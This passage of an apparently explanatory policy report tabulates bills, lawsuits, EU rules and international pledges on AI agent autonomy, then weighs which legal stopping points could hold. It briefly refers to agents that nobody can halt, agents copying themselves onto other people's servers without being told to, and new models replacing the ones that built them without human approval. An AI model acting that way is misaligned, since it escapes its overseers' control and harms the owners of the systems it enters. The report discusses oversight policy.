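| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Limit on autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | No, but the government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | No, it would license releases |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Possible, if CAISI specifies a level of human oversight |
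| California's suit | Before the court | No, it concerns one company's safeguards and statements |
| Nonprofits' suit | Before the court | No, it seeks a halt to more advanced models |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | In force | No, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Paris Call | Signed, voluntary | No, only testing and alerts |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed | In principle, with no text yet |
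| UN appeal | Request to governments | None specified |

### Which stopping points could hold

Governments can already restrict particular closed models and hold companies liable for damage their agents do. The US government can block a model, as it did with Anthropic's, and the EU can order one off the European market. Courts can make a company pay when its agent breaks into someone else's systems. Hacking laws also apply to a person who directs an agent to copy itself onto other people's servers, but prosecutors usually have to prove intent, which is difficult if the agent did it without being told to. Model providers could immediately start cutting off customers who run agents that nobody can stop.

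Regulators would need new powers to enforce most of the useful limits on autonomy. An inspector generally can't require a firm to name someone who can halt its agents and have that person demonstrate it. American regulators also can't require a laboratory to get human approval before a new model replaces the one that helped build it. The SAFE AI Act would provide a basis for requiring that approval, and the rule would be practical to enforce because it would cover so few laboratories. A rule on halting agents would cover far more companies, so a legislature would do better to start with agents that hold broad credentials or can take irreversible actions, and to require insurers to check the rest.

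A worldwide ban on fully autonomous agents would be symbolic for now, since the countries that build the best models haven't agreed to one and no body could inspect them. A national law against running an open-weight model at home without an approval step would also be symbolic, though it might discourage cautious people and would give prosecutors a charge to bring after an agent had done harm, if they could find its owner.
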